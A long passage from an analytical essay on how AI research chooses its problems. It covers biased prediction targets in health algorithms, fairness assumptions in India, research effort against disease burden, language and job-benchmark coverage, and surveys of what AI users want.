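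The study also helps separate the effect of the target from the effect of the data. Pierson and colleagues retrained the network without any Black patients, and then on five equally large, more varied sets that included them. The network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the doctors' grades did when trained without Black patients, and 4.9 times as much on average when trained with them. A network trained to predict pain therefore explained more of the gap than the grades did even without Black patients in its training data, but including them roughly doubled the amount it explained.

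This could affect treatment, because surgeons are more likely to replace a knee with a high grade, and some American insurers require the grade before they approve the operation (Kohn, Sassoon and Fernando, 2016, *Classifications in Brief*). Pierson and colleagues calculated that if surgeons considered only knees with severe pain and a high grade, 11 percent of Black patients' knees would qualify, and that using the network's score in place of the grade would raise this to 22 percent. This is a simulation, and nobody has shown that the additional patients would benefit from surgery.

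Pierson and colleagues note that doctors developed the scale in White British populations, and suggest that it may therefore miss causes of pain in other people. Kellgren and Lawrence introduced the scale in *Radiological Assessment of Osteo-Arthrosis* (1957). Kellgren had earlier studied rheumatism in coal miners in north-west England. To test whether two readers would agree on the grades, he and Lawrence used 510 X-rays of various joints from 85 people aged 55 to 64, chosen at random from an urban population.

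That is a narrow sample for a scale that doctors now use around the world, but the sample may not be why the scale misses so much pain. As Kohn and colleagues explain, Kellgren and Lawrence wanted a standard reference for surveys and clinical trials, so they needed grades that different readers would agree on. The scale also leaves out arthritis behind the kneecap and works poorly for knees that have lost cartilage without growing bony spurs. These faults affect patients of any race, and would contribute to the racial gap only if such damage is more common or more painful among Black patients. Pierson and colleagues' results make that plausible but don't establish it.

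### Fairness rules that assume American institutions

Obermeyer and Pierson compared Black and White patients because race is central to inequality in the United States and because American hospitals record it. Other countries have different social divisions and keep different records. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues at Google interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers for *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021). Most were in India, and all had long worked with marginalised Indian communities or on social justice. The team also examined Indian policies, news reports and AI systems already in use.

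Some critics argue that methods for making algorithms fair rest on American categories and institutions. Most of the research is about race and gender, and it borrows terms such as "disparate impact" from American discrimination law. Researchers also assume, usually without saying so, that each record in a data set describes one person. In India, women often borrow phones, and the male head of a household may answer a survey on a woman's behalf. As a result, records counted as women's can describe the habits and opinions of men, even when the data set contains the right number of women.

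Caste, a system of ranked groups into which people are born, is hard to see in data that don't mention it, though a surname or an occupation can reveal it. American researchers often use postcodes as a clue to race because American cities have a history of segregation, but many Indian postcodes contain both slums and expensive houses. The meaning of a clue can also vary within India. One computer scientist told Sambasivan and colleagues that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai, but that in a village its owner is "the richest in town".

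Apps that warn women of unsafe areas rely on users' reports. Several interviewees said that the users were mostly middle class, and that the areas they marked as unsafe tended to be slums and the neighbourhoods of Muslims and of Dalits, the group that the caste system ranks lowest. An algorithm trained on these reports would predict where middle-class users feel uneasy, which may differ from where women are attacked. The police might then patrol the wrong areas.

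India also has its own legal idea of fairness. Its constitution provides for reservations, which are quotas of places in education and public employment for Dalits and other disadvantaged groups. Nearly all the interviewees suggested reservations as a possible way to make algorithms fair. Quotas can conflict with a popular American-derived standard called equal opportunity, which requires an algorithm to select the same proportion of qualified people in every group.

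Suppose a college has 110 places, and that 400 applicants from privileged castes and 40 Dalits are qualified. An algorithm that meets the equal-opportunity standard admits a quarter of each group, or 100 and 10. A 30 percent quota reserves 33 places for Dalits, so 83 percent of the qualified Dalits get in, compared with 19 percent of the others. An algorithm that follows the quota is therefore badly biased by the equal-opportunity standard, while one that meets that standard violates the quota. More data can't settle which is right, because the two standards are based on different views of what fairness requires.

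Interviewees also complained about a lack of recourse, meaning a way to challenge a decision or have a mistake put right. These complaints have even less to do with data. One interviewee described a blind passenger who wanted to pay for a ride electronically. The driver insisted on cash and left, and the passenger had no way to report it. Others said that automated systems had replaced the local officials who used to help people fix problems with welfare payments. When the payments stop, people don't know whom to ask, and they still wouldn't know if the model had equal error rates for every caste.

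Interviews like these are good for finding problems an outsider wouldn't think to look for, but they can't show how common those problems are. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed people who work on injustice and so see more of it than most. The paper may also overstate the contrast with the West. It describes American companies as fairly responsive to complaints about bias, but the Black patients in Obermeyer's study had no practical way to discover that an algorithm had passed them over.

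The interviews are also evidence against treating India as a single culture. Many interviewees said that AI developers in India are mostly men from privileged castes who know little about the people their systems affect. If so, after a project moves from California to Bengaluru, the people who choose the prediction target may be Indian but still know little about the lives of Dalit sanitation workers.

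### Culture or convenience

The data CarCorp had can explain its choice of target without any appeal to culture. The company had credit scores but not dealers' decisions, and a team in another country with the same records might well have chosen the same cut-off. American law did keep CarCorp from getting exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. Different laws might have led to a different target, but a study of one company in one country can't show whether they would have.

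Convenience also explains much of the choice to predict cost. Insurers already hold detailed records of what each patient's care costs, while health has many aspects and no single agreed measure. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* called past spending a common benchmark for medical need. Non-profit hospitals, academics and government agencies built similar algorithms, so the profit motive can't be the whole explanation. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) traces such errors to practical compromises in choosing which outcome to predict.

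Obermeyer and colleagues call the company's choice to predict cost reasonable, because the hospital programmes exist at least partly to save money. According to *From Data to Wisdom* (2026), predicted spending can help an insurer set its prices and reserves, but may be the wrong way to decide who should get extra care.

The choice is still not neutral. The second of the two claims about culture and AI covers institutional assumptions as well as cultural ones, and the cost algorithm is strong evidence for the institutional part. Its designers only had to assume that equally ill people receive equally expensive care, which is easy to believe for anyone who knows patients mainly from their bills. They could assume this without believing that Black patients need less care.

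The evidence that national culture shapes targets is much weaker. A good test would compare similar programmes in countries that pay for health care differently, to see whether hospitals that don't bill for each treatment choose a different target. None of these studies makes that comparison. The knee scale even suggests that a measure can stay in use outside the setting it was made for, since American insurers adopted a scale that two doctors had devised in Britain for surveys and trials.

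### Is a better target just a repair?

Engineers could reply that a bad target is an ordinary technical fault. Obermeyer and colleagues partly agree, writing that "label biases are fixable" (a label is the recorded value of the target that a model learns to predict). Their results support this because the company removed most of the measured bias by changing the target while keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. Pierson and colleagues improved on doctors' grades by using a pain questionnaire that patients had already filled in, and neither this change nor the company's required reforming American society first.

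The reply is right that the repair can be easy, but somebody still has to decide what counts as an improvement. In Obermeyer's experiment, the patients ranked highest by the illness model accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, compared with 16.5 percent for those ranked highest by the cost model. A hospital that mainly wants to reduce its spending might therefore consider the illness model worse. Predicting avoidable costs is a possible compromise, and it would still select many more Black patients than predicting total cost. But a hospital can't work out from the data how much money it should give up to reach sicker people.

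The new target also has a weakness, because a chronic illness appears in the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that medical data undercount illness among people who get poor care or can't easily reach it. Counting diagnoses is probably much fairer than counting dollars, but it still misses people who never see a doctor, just as hospital admissions would miss the Malawian woman who bled at home. Blood tests or home visits could find some of these people, but would cost far more than switching to a different database column.

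Faults can also go unnoticed, because developers usually test a model on records with the same kind of label they used for training. As Passi and Barocas explain, if the labels are wrong in the same way in both sets, the test can't reveal the model's mistakes. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they had the algorithm's scores alongside patients' costs, illnesses and race, a combination outside researchers rarely get. A similar study of caste in India would be much harder because data on jobs, education and other outcomes by social group are often not public, as Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees complained.

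*Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) surveys work on fairness at each stage of building a model. It finds that most of this work adjusts the statistical model, while problem formulation, the stage where a goal is turned into a prediction target, is understudied. The paper also reports an exercise with 37 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The students heard a lecture on how design choices can cause harm, then worked in teams to define a prediction task. In the team that chose organ transplants, some students defined the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would. A model can learn the second task from hospital records, but those records don't establish whether the right person received the organ.

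## Counts of which problems AI research takes up

Passi and Barocas learned how CarCorp chose a target because one of them worked there, but researchers can't observe every AI project from the inside. They study which problems the field as a whole takes up by counting papers, clinical trials, products or benchmark tasks, sorting them by subject, and comparing the counts with some measure of need. Much of this work is bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications.

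The calculation resembles the representation ratio, with papers in place of web pages and need in place of population:

research intensity = share of papers ÷ share of need

Anyone with access to a database can count papers, but need is harder to measure because someone has to define it first.

### What counts as need

Researchers can ask experts to rank priorities, but most studies of health research use disease burden, which they measure in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). A disease's DALYs are the years of life lost to early death plus the years people live with the disease, weighted by its severity:

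DALYs = years lost to early death + (years lived with the disease × severity weight)

Suppose that a full life lasts 80 years and that chronic back pain has a severity weight of 0.2. A woman who bleeds to death in childbirth at 30 adds 50 DALYs, and a man who has back pain for ten years adds 2, so her death counts as much as 25 cases like his. If the weight were 0.4, her death would count as much as 12.5 cases. People choose both the weight and the length of a full life, and the ranking of diseases depends on those choices. Counting only deaths would avoid the need for a weight, but back pain would then add almost nothing to the measured burden.

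*Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* (Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues, 2020) compared the burden of 134 diseases, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), with the number of papers on them from 2010 to 2014. One group of diseases, which includes breast cancer and Alzheimer's disease, causes more burden per person in rich countries than in poorer ones. It accounted for 34 percent of the papers and 13 percent of the world's DALYs, a ratio of 2.6. Another group, which includes malaria and diarrhoeal diseases, causes at least 35 times as much burden per person in low- and middle-income countries as in rich ones. It accounted for 4 percent of the papers and 14 percent of the DALYs, a ratio of 0.29. The first group had about nine times as many papers per unit of burden as the second.

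A disease with a low ratio doesn't necessarily need more research. *Global Ophthalmology Research Output Relative to Disease Burden and National Income*, a 2026 study of five eye conditions, found that refractive disorders, such as short-sightedness, caused 45.4 percent of the burden but received 23.2 percent of the papers. Glaucoma caused 5.2 percent of the burden and received 30.6 percent of the papers, so its ratio was more than 11 times as high. Doctors can't restore sight lost to glaucoma, but glasses correct short-sightedness, so people whose short-sightedness is uncorrected need an optician more than they need further research. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues make the same point about complications of childbirth, for which treatments often exist but don't reach the women who need them.

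The results also depend on which diseases are compared. Komorizono, Tamaki and colleagues (2026), in *Research intensity for neglected tropical diseases and other infectious diseases*, fitted a trend line to burden and publications for 67 infectious diseases, then measured how far each disease was above or below it. From 2020 to 2023, the 18 neglected tropical diseases in the study were no further below the line, as a group, than the other infectious diseases. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the line was based only on infections, which as a whole could still get less research than cancer.

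### The reasons researchers give

Another way to learn why researchers take up a problem is to read what they write about it. Abeba Birhane and colleagues did this for 100 highly cited machine-learning papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading conferences. They labelled the values expressed in more than 3,500 sentences and identified 67 values (Birhane 2021, *Automating Ambiguity*, doctoral thesis). Agreement between the readers was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

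*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value in a study by Birhane and colleagues, with 87 percent of the papers endorsing it. The version of that study published in 2022 as *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* reports that only 15 percent of the papers explained how their project connected to a need in society, and that 1 percent discussed possible harm.

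These results are dated, since even the newest papers came out before chatbots were in wide use. They also reflect what authors wrote for reviewers, which may differ from why they chose the work. A researcher who wants better speech recognition for Chichewa still has to show that her system beats the previous one, so her paper would also be counted under performance. The low figure for needs in society is more informative, because authors could have mentioned a need in a sentence or two.

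In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues automated the method to apply it to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, including performance, novelty, fairness and implications for society, and built word lists to detect each one. The lists' F1 scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Abstracts in computer vision emphasised performance, novelty and how widely a method applies. Those in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology, mentioned openness more often and novelty less.

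Seven of the ten values became more common in AI abstracts over the decade. Jiang and colleagues think AI researchers learned to state their values more clearly. The researchers may instead have come to care about more things, and counting words from a list can't show which explanation is right. Neither study compares authors from different countries, so the results describe the customs of the profession as a whole.

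### Research stayed put while diseases changed

The largest study of health research, *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025), covers all methods, not only AI. It linked 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 to 16 categories of disease. The researchers used a language model to match the subject terms librarians assign to papers with the categories used in disease-burden data. The model matched 94.9 percent correctly, compared with 67.0 percent for the older method, according to Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals Risk of Widening Divide in Global Health Research*.

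Schmallenbach and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when every category has the same share of papers as of DALYs and grows as the shares move apart. It fell by about half between 1999 and 2019. To find out why, they recalculated it with each category's share of papers held at its 1999 level, so that only the disease burden changed, and the divergence fell almost exactly as it had in reality. It didn't fall at all when they held the burden fixed and let the papers change.

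For example, suppose infections cause 60 percent of a country's disease burden and heart disease 40 percent, while 30 percent of papers are about infections and 70 percent about heart disease. If vaccines and clean water cut infections to 40 percent of the burden, the gap between infections' share of the burden and their share of papers shrinks from 30 points to 10, even though scientists are still studying the same subjects.

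Worldwide, infections, malnutrition and deaths around birth became a smaller part of the disease burden, while the share from heart and circulatory disease grew by about 4 percentage points. Shares of research hardly changed, even when the comparison allowed ten years for scientists to respond. Sub-Saharan Africa was the only region that increased its relative research effort on the infections, nutritional deficiencies and problems of pregnancy and birth that weigh most heavily there.

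COVID-19 was the exception. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis caused about 8 percent of the world's disease burden in 2019 and received 3 percent of the papers, but in 2020 they received at least 12 percent. Scientists can evidently change subject quickly when governments and funders want them to, so specialised training can't be the whole reason they usually don't.

Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the divergence to grow again, from 0.18 in 2021 to 0.27 in 2050, because infections have less room to decline further. They also estimate that a 20-year withdrawal of US public money from research led by scientists abroad would undo almost half of the past improvement. These projections extend old trends, which can break quickly, as the pandemic showed.

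### AI research on disease

Tran, Vu and colleagues (2019) made the first comparison of AI papers with disease burden in *Global Evolution of Research in Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine*. They collected 27,451 papers published up to 2018 and counted those on each of 25 high-burden conditions. The table gives some of their counts for machine learning.

| Condition | Rank by DALYs | Machine-learning papers |
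|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 1 | 357 |
| Neonatal disorders | 2 | 22 |
| Stroke | 3 | 99 |
| Diarrhoea | 7 | 0 |
| Cancer | 12 | 767 |
| Malaria | 15 | 38 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 24 | 314 |

Tran and colleagues also give totals, such as 4,492 papers for cancer and 73 for neonatal disorders, but these are less reliable because each adds the counts by technique to the counts by use, so a paper can be counted twice. The cancer total includes 1,774 entries for robotics, much of which is robotic surgery. Cancer's rank is also doubtful, since Tran and colleagues call it the second leading cause of death in the same paper. Other search words, such as "newborn" or "preterm", might have found more work on neonatal disorders, but probably not enough to close the 14-to-1 gap with Alzheimer's disease.

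Later counts sort AI work by medical specialty instead of by burden. Radiology accounts for 1,059 (78 percent) of the 1,357 AI devices in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, and cardiovascular medicine, the next largest specialty, accounts for 126. In the clinical AI papers that Celi and colleagues examined, pathology came second to radiology with 9.1 percent. Radiology and pathology both work from images, which suit AI well, but a radiology device may be for any disease that shows up on a scan. The 78 percent is therefore better evidence of the kind of data AI companies use than of which diseases they consider important.

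Clinical trials have a different pattern. Kwon (2025), in *Beyond the Growth*, found 596 registered trials of AI, of which 22.8 percent were in gastroenterology and 20.1 percent in cancer. Nine (1.5 percent) were in infectious diseases, though some tuberculosis trials may be among the 46 in lung medicine. None of the 12 named categories was for pregnancy or newborns.

China accounted for 35.6 percent of countries' participations in these trials and the United States for 8.5 percent. The United States and China together produce about 45 percent of clinical research that uses AI, according to *The global geography of artificial intelligence in life science research*, while the countries of Africa and Latin America contribute little. The trials therefore don't fit a simple account in which Western researchers impose their priorities on everyone else, and the papers don't fit it very well either.

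In China, research on medical informatics, a field that includes AI, roughly follows need. *Measuring the Interactions Between Health Demand, Informatics Supply, and Technological Applications* compared papers in the field with the Chinese burden of 24 diseases. Differences in burden accounted for 41 percent of the variation in the number of papers. But *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, a 2014 study of health research of all kinds, found that a disease's worldwide burden accounted for none of the variation in how much it was studied. Countries seem to study their own illnesses to some extent, so worldwide research mostly follows the illnesses of the countries that publish most.

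Many medical AI tools are meant to deliver known treatments to more people, so they can be needed even for diseases that, as in the eye example, already have good treatments. The test for retinal damage in Thailand found patients whom specialists already knew how to treat, and a phone service for pregnant women refers them to existing care. For tools like these, disease burden is a better measure of need than it is for laboratory research. The low count of 22 papers on neonatal disorders is therefore harder to defend than a shortage of new laboratory work on the same disorders would be.

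### Does AI narrow science?

AI may also change which problems other scientists study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75 percent.

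Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, so that papers on similar subjects were close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers than for others. AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields.

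Hao and colleagues go further in the abstract, stating that adopting AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". Their measurement doesn't establish that, because papers that don't use AI outnumber those that do by more than 130 to 1, so science as a whole could still study as wide a range of topics as before. AI papers also share vocabulary, such as "neural network", which could place them closer together even when their subjects differ. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully identify cause and effect.

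They also found evidence of why AI papers cluster. How much scientists used AI on a topic was related to the amount of available data, and had almost nothing to do with the topic's popularity, the impact of earlier work on it or its priority for funders. Scientists who use AI also publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, which gives the others a reason to move towards topics with plenty of data.

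AI supplied the data in the case of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Determining a structure in the lab can take months or years, and by 2020 scientists had solved the structures of fewer than 0.1 percent of known proteins, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight*. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins at once.

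Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied the release's effect on research by comparing proteins that had no known structure beforehand with proteins that already had one. Basic research on the first group rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the second. Because the release was sudden and mattered most for proteins without a known structure, this comparison is better evidence of cause and effect than one between papers that do and don't use AI.

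Other studies disagree about how AlphaFold2 affected laboratory work. Hill and Stein found that scientists kept determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, found that experiments increased but shifted towards proteins closer to existing knowledge. Among proteins with usable predictions of the whole structure, follow-up experiments on those already studied rose by 64 percent. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, also counted experimental structures, but found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold2's release.

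A protein can attract more basic research without anyone determining its structure in a laboratory, so Hill and Stein's main result is compatible with either of the others. It is also compatible with the clustering Hao and colleagues found. When scientists need existing data to use AI, they choose topics that already have data. AlphaFold2 gave them data on proteins that few people had studied, and some of them switched to studying those proteins.

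### Research on languages

The natural measures of need for language technology are the number of languages and the number of people who speak them. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, a 2020 paper by Pratik Joshi, Sebastin Santy and colleagues, sorted 2,485 languages into six classes by the amount of labelled data in two large catalogues and the amount of unlabelled text on Wikipedia. (NLP, or natural language processing, is computing that deals with human language.) The top class had seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. The bottom class had 2,191 languages with hardly any data of either kind, and more than a billion people spoke them.

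The percentage of neglected languages is therefore much larger than the percentage of neglected people, and which one matters more is a judgement. Damián Blasi, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Graham Neubig built that choice into a formula in 2022, in *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages*. They scored how well technology works in each language, from 0 to 1, and took a weighted average:

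global score = sum of (weight of language × score in language)

The weight of a language is its number of speakers raised to a power, τ, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all languages. Every speaker counts equally when τ is 1, and every language does when τ is 0. Suppose a technology scores 0.9 in a language with 90 million speakers and 0.4 in one with 10 million. The global score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 if speakers count equally, but 0.65 if languages do. Developers can usually raise the first score most by working on large languages, but they can raise the second as much by improving a small language as a large one.

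Blasi and colleagues also found that the economic power of a language's speakers is a better predictor of how much research the language gets than the number of speakers. This is some of the clearest evidence that money affects which problems researchers choose, although rich countries also have more linguists and more text online.

Both studies predate the recent jump in language models' abilities, and the best models now score far higher in languages such as Chichewa than most people would have expected then. But effort is still concentrated on a small number of languages. Most of the languages that Wilson and colleagues counted on Hugging Face had no dataset of their own.

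### Which jobs AI agents practise

Developers choose which tasks from people's work to train and test AI agents on. For *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) gathered 43 benchmarks with 72,342 tasks. They used a language model to match a sample of the tasks to O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Two people checked 90 of the matches and agreed with each other and with the model about 90 percent of the time.

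Most of the tasks belonged to computing and mathematics, which together employ 7.6 percent of American workers. Management accounted for 1.4 percent of the matches, architecture and engineering for 0.7 percent, and law for 0.3 percent. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88 percent of management work is digital, as is about 70 percent of the work in each of the other neglected fields, so they are not neglected for being hard to do on a computer. The benchmarks also largely left out dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

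These shares depend on which benchmarks are included. Three very large ones supply about two-thirds of the 72,342 tasks, though Wang and colleagues limited their influence by sampling. The count also gives each task the same weight, however widely its benchmark is used. Still, only an unusual choice of benchmarks would miss a large body of tests for lawyers.

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI tried to choose work by its economic importance. It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US economic output. Within each sector, it took the five occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60 percent of the tasks can be done on a computer. Professionals from the resulting 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, wrote tasks based on their own work.

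In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the 220 public GDPval tasks covered more kinds of work than nearly all the other benchmarks, so choosing tasks by economic output broadened the range. But it also treats an occupation's total wages as the measure of its value. An occupation with a million workers who earn $100,000 each ranks above one with two million workers who earn $40,000 each, because its total wages are $100 billion rather than $80 billion. The ranking leaves out unpaid work, such as caring for a sick parent.

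The result would differ by country. Farming contributes only about 1 percent of US output, so it fails the first test. In Malawi it would pass easily, but most farmers would fail the second test because they don't work at a computer. GDPval states that it excludes manual work and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how or on communication between people. Its first version uses American data, but someone could repeat the method with Malawian data and a different rule about computers.

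Others have widened the list since. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) describes *GDPWorks*, a set of 83 tasks that adds 36 occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, but does not weight them by output. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 jobs that clients had paid for on Upwork, a freelancing website. It includes only jobs with a fixed price and clear requirements, and excludes hourly work because its scope and results are harder to judge. The benchmark is therefore limited to tasks that clients paid for and that are easy to mark.

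### Culture and its rivals

A mismatch between research and need may come from the culture of the people who choose the problems, but it may also come from who can pay, where data exist, where researchers work, or which results are easy to score. These causes often coincide. For a cancer that is common in rich countries, patients have insurance, hospitals have digital scans, universities are nearby, and a biopsy can settle whether the AI was right.

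Management helps to separate two of them, ability to pay and ease of scoring. It has very few benchmarks, although it is well paid and mostly digital and should have many if developers simply chose the most lucrative work. Wang and colleagues blame "methodological convenience", meaning that developers prefer tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Software suits this because a program can run the code to test whether it works, whereas a good decision about whom to promote may take years to recognise. Ease of scoring seems to matter more than ability to pay in this case, much as developers of image models got better results on a convenient benchmark by using only English data.

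Ability to pay matters more in drug development. About 70 percent of AI research and development on drugs between 2018 and 2022 went to a few areas, mainly cancer and neurology, with a temporary surge for COVID-19. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* attributes this to market incentives and good datasets. Profit can't be the only reason, though, because Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that 23 large drug companies spread their research across diseases in much the same way as public institutions do. Companies may influence public research by funding some of it, or both may be responding to the same nearby patients.

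Much of the imbalance in health research comes from where researchers work. Rich countries have 16 percent of the world's people and produce close to 80 percent of the papers on disease. Only 3 percent of those papers are about diseases found almost entirely in poorer countries, but they make up 58 percent of all papers on those diseases. Low-income countries devote 36 percent of their papers to the same diseases but produce only 6 percent of the papers on them. Rich countries do more research on these diseases than one would expect from the illnesses of their own people.

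*State of the evidence*, a study of randomised trials, examines separately how the number of trials for a disease varies with the size and location of its burden. A 10 percent increase in a disease's burden was associated with about 7 percent more trials, and a 10 percent shift of the burden towards richer countries with about 4 percent more. The second result could reflect a shortage of researchers or of customers in poor countries, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

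The difference between 36 and 3 percent does not prove that culture affects which problems scientists choose. Scientists in low-income countries live among different diseases, so they may choose different problems even though they have the same priorities as scientists elsewhere. Evidence of a cultural effect would have to show that people from different cultures choose different problems even when their needs, money and data are similar.

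The closest thing to that is in middle-income countries. In the group that includes China, Brazil and South Africa, the diseases that weigh most heavily on rich countries caused 19 percent of the disease burden but received 30 percent of the papers. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues suggest citations as a possible reason. When researchers in these countries worked without foreign partners, their papers on the diseases of rich countries were cited more than their papers on the diseases of poor ones. If researchers choose topics partly for citations, the cause is an academic norm, the kind of institutional assumption the second claim is about. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues call this idea speculative. Promotion rules in many of these countries also reward publication in leading journals more than citations, and those journals accepted papers on both kinds of disease about equally often.

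The United States took part in ten of the 20 mental-health AI trials in Kwon's count, though it accounted for only 8.5 percent of all participations. Americans may be readier to treat distress as an illness or to discuss it with a machine, or American companies may sell more mental-health apps. Kwon didn't try to choose between these explanations, and ten trials are too few to do so.

The availability of data explains a good deal of both Hao and colleagues' results and radiology's dominance. But it depends on what data people earlier paid to collect and chose to keep. A hospital has millions of digital scans because doctors ordered them and insurers paid for them. When AI researchers choose a problem because data exist for it, they inherit those earlier choices, including cultural ones, whether or not they share the beliefs behind them.

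### Models that can take on any problem

An optimist could reply that these counts reflect a time when each AI system did one thing. A system built to find lung tumours can't be used to treat diarrhoea, but people can bring their own problems to a general-purpose language model. OpenAI didn't build GPT-4o for clinics in Nairobi, but Penda Health used it there. A midwife who asks a chatbot about a newborn's breathing doesn't appear in any count of papers on neonatal AI, so the counts may increasingly underestimate the help that such patients get.

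The emphasis on programming may also do less harm than one would expect from its share of tasks. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that software is useful in many kinds of work, so an agent that programs well can help an accountant or a biologist. They add that general programming tests miss much of what is particular to other fields.

This reply is right about the many problems that a user can describe in words and that the model already has enough knowledge to solve. For these, the developer's choice of problem matters less than it did in 2019. It still matters for abilities that don't follow from the ones developers test. If benchmarks don't test how models deal with people, a company can release a model without noticing that it is bad at calming a frightened patient.

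Many problems also take more than a better answer to solve. A general model can't read a scan that no clinic has the equipment to take, and it can't run a clinical trial by itself. AlphaFold2 had some of this generality, since its predictions covered both neglected and well-known proteins and were free for anyone to use. Basic research on the neglected proteins grew within a few years. Hill and Stein have found no sign yet that early drug development has followed, though they think it may. Turning a predicted structure into a medicine takes years of expensive work, and AlphaFold2's release did not make the patients who would benefit any better able to pay for the medicine.

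## What people ask of AI and who should choose its problems

In a few studies, researchers have asked chatbot users, health experts and speakers of small languages what they would ask of AI. Counts of papers and measures of disease burden don't include this information.

### What Claude users wished for

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, asked the questions and adapted its follow-ups to the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports on the 80,508 people who took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. The main question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then sorted each person's answer into a single category.

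| Main wish | People (%) |
|---|---|
| Doing better work while AI handles routine tasks | 18.8 |
| Personal growth or wellbeing | 13.7 |
| Help with organising life | 13.5 |
| More free time | 11.1 |
| Financial independence | 9.7 |
| Solving society's problems, such as disease and poverty | 9.4 |
| Starting or growing a business | 8.7 |
| Learning | 8.4 |
| Creative work | 5.6 |

Many people first talked about productivity, then named a different wish when Claude asked what being more productive would let them do. An office worker in Colombia, for example, valued being more efficient because it had left time to cook with their mother. If the interviews had been shorter, more people would probably have ended up in the productivity category.

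Wishes varied by region. The wish to start a business was most prominent in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America, where people described AI as a way to manage without investors or staff. Learning was the main wish of 14 percent of people in Central Asia and 13 percent in South Asia, compared with 8 percent worldwide. North Americans and Oceanians were especially likely to want help organising their lives. East Asia had the highest shares of people wishing for personal growth (19 percent) and financial independence (15 percent).

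Fears about AI also varied by region. In Western Europe, 17 percent of people worried about surveillance and privacy, compared with 7 percent in East Asia. East Asians worried more about losing the ability to think for themselves.

These differences are some of the most direct evidence that people in different places would give AI different problems to solve. But they are modest, and money may explain many of them. An entrepreneur in Uganda told the interviewer that funding is very hard to get in Africa, but someone in Ohio whom every bank had turned down might want the same thing from AI. The answers from East Asia suggest the influence of culture more strongly, because people there often connected financial independence with duties to their families. One Korean user, for example, wanted money to support ageing parents. But Anthropic noticed this pattern by reading quotations and didn't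 count how often it occurred.

The sample is also far from representative of the world. About half the interviewees lived in North America, Western Europe or Oceania. Roughly 2,000, or 2.5 percent, lived in sub-Saharan Africa, far below the region's share of the world's population. All the interviewees already used Claude, and Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) acknowledges that they used personal accounts and chose to respond. People who have no internet access, or who tried a chatbot and gave up, might want something else.

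The company's own model sorted the answers, which adds another uncertainty. If someone wants to finish work by five, Claude has to classify that as a wish for better work or for free time. The second and third categories differ by only about 160 people, so slightly different sorting rules could reverse their order. Some people may also have been reluctant to tell an AI that they wanted less AI.

Anthropic (2026) also had the polling company YouGov survey 51,993 Americans, with responses weighted to match the US population. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases came first, chosen by 48 percent, followed by helping people with disabilities, at 36 percent. Therapy and reducing loneliness came last. These results differ from those of the interviews but don't contradict them, because the survey had people choose from a list, while the interviews asked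 what AI could do for them personally. Still, developers who read only one of the two might choose different problems, such as office assistance after the interviews or cancer after the survey.

### What health experts ranked

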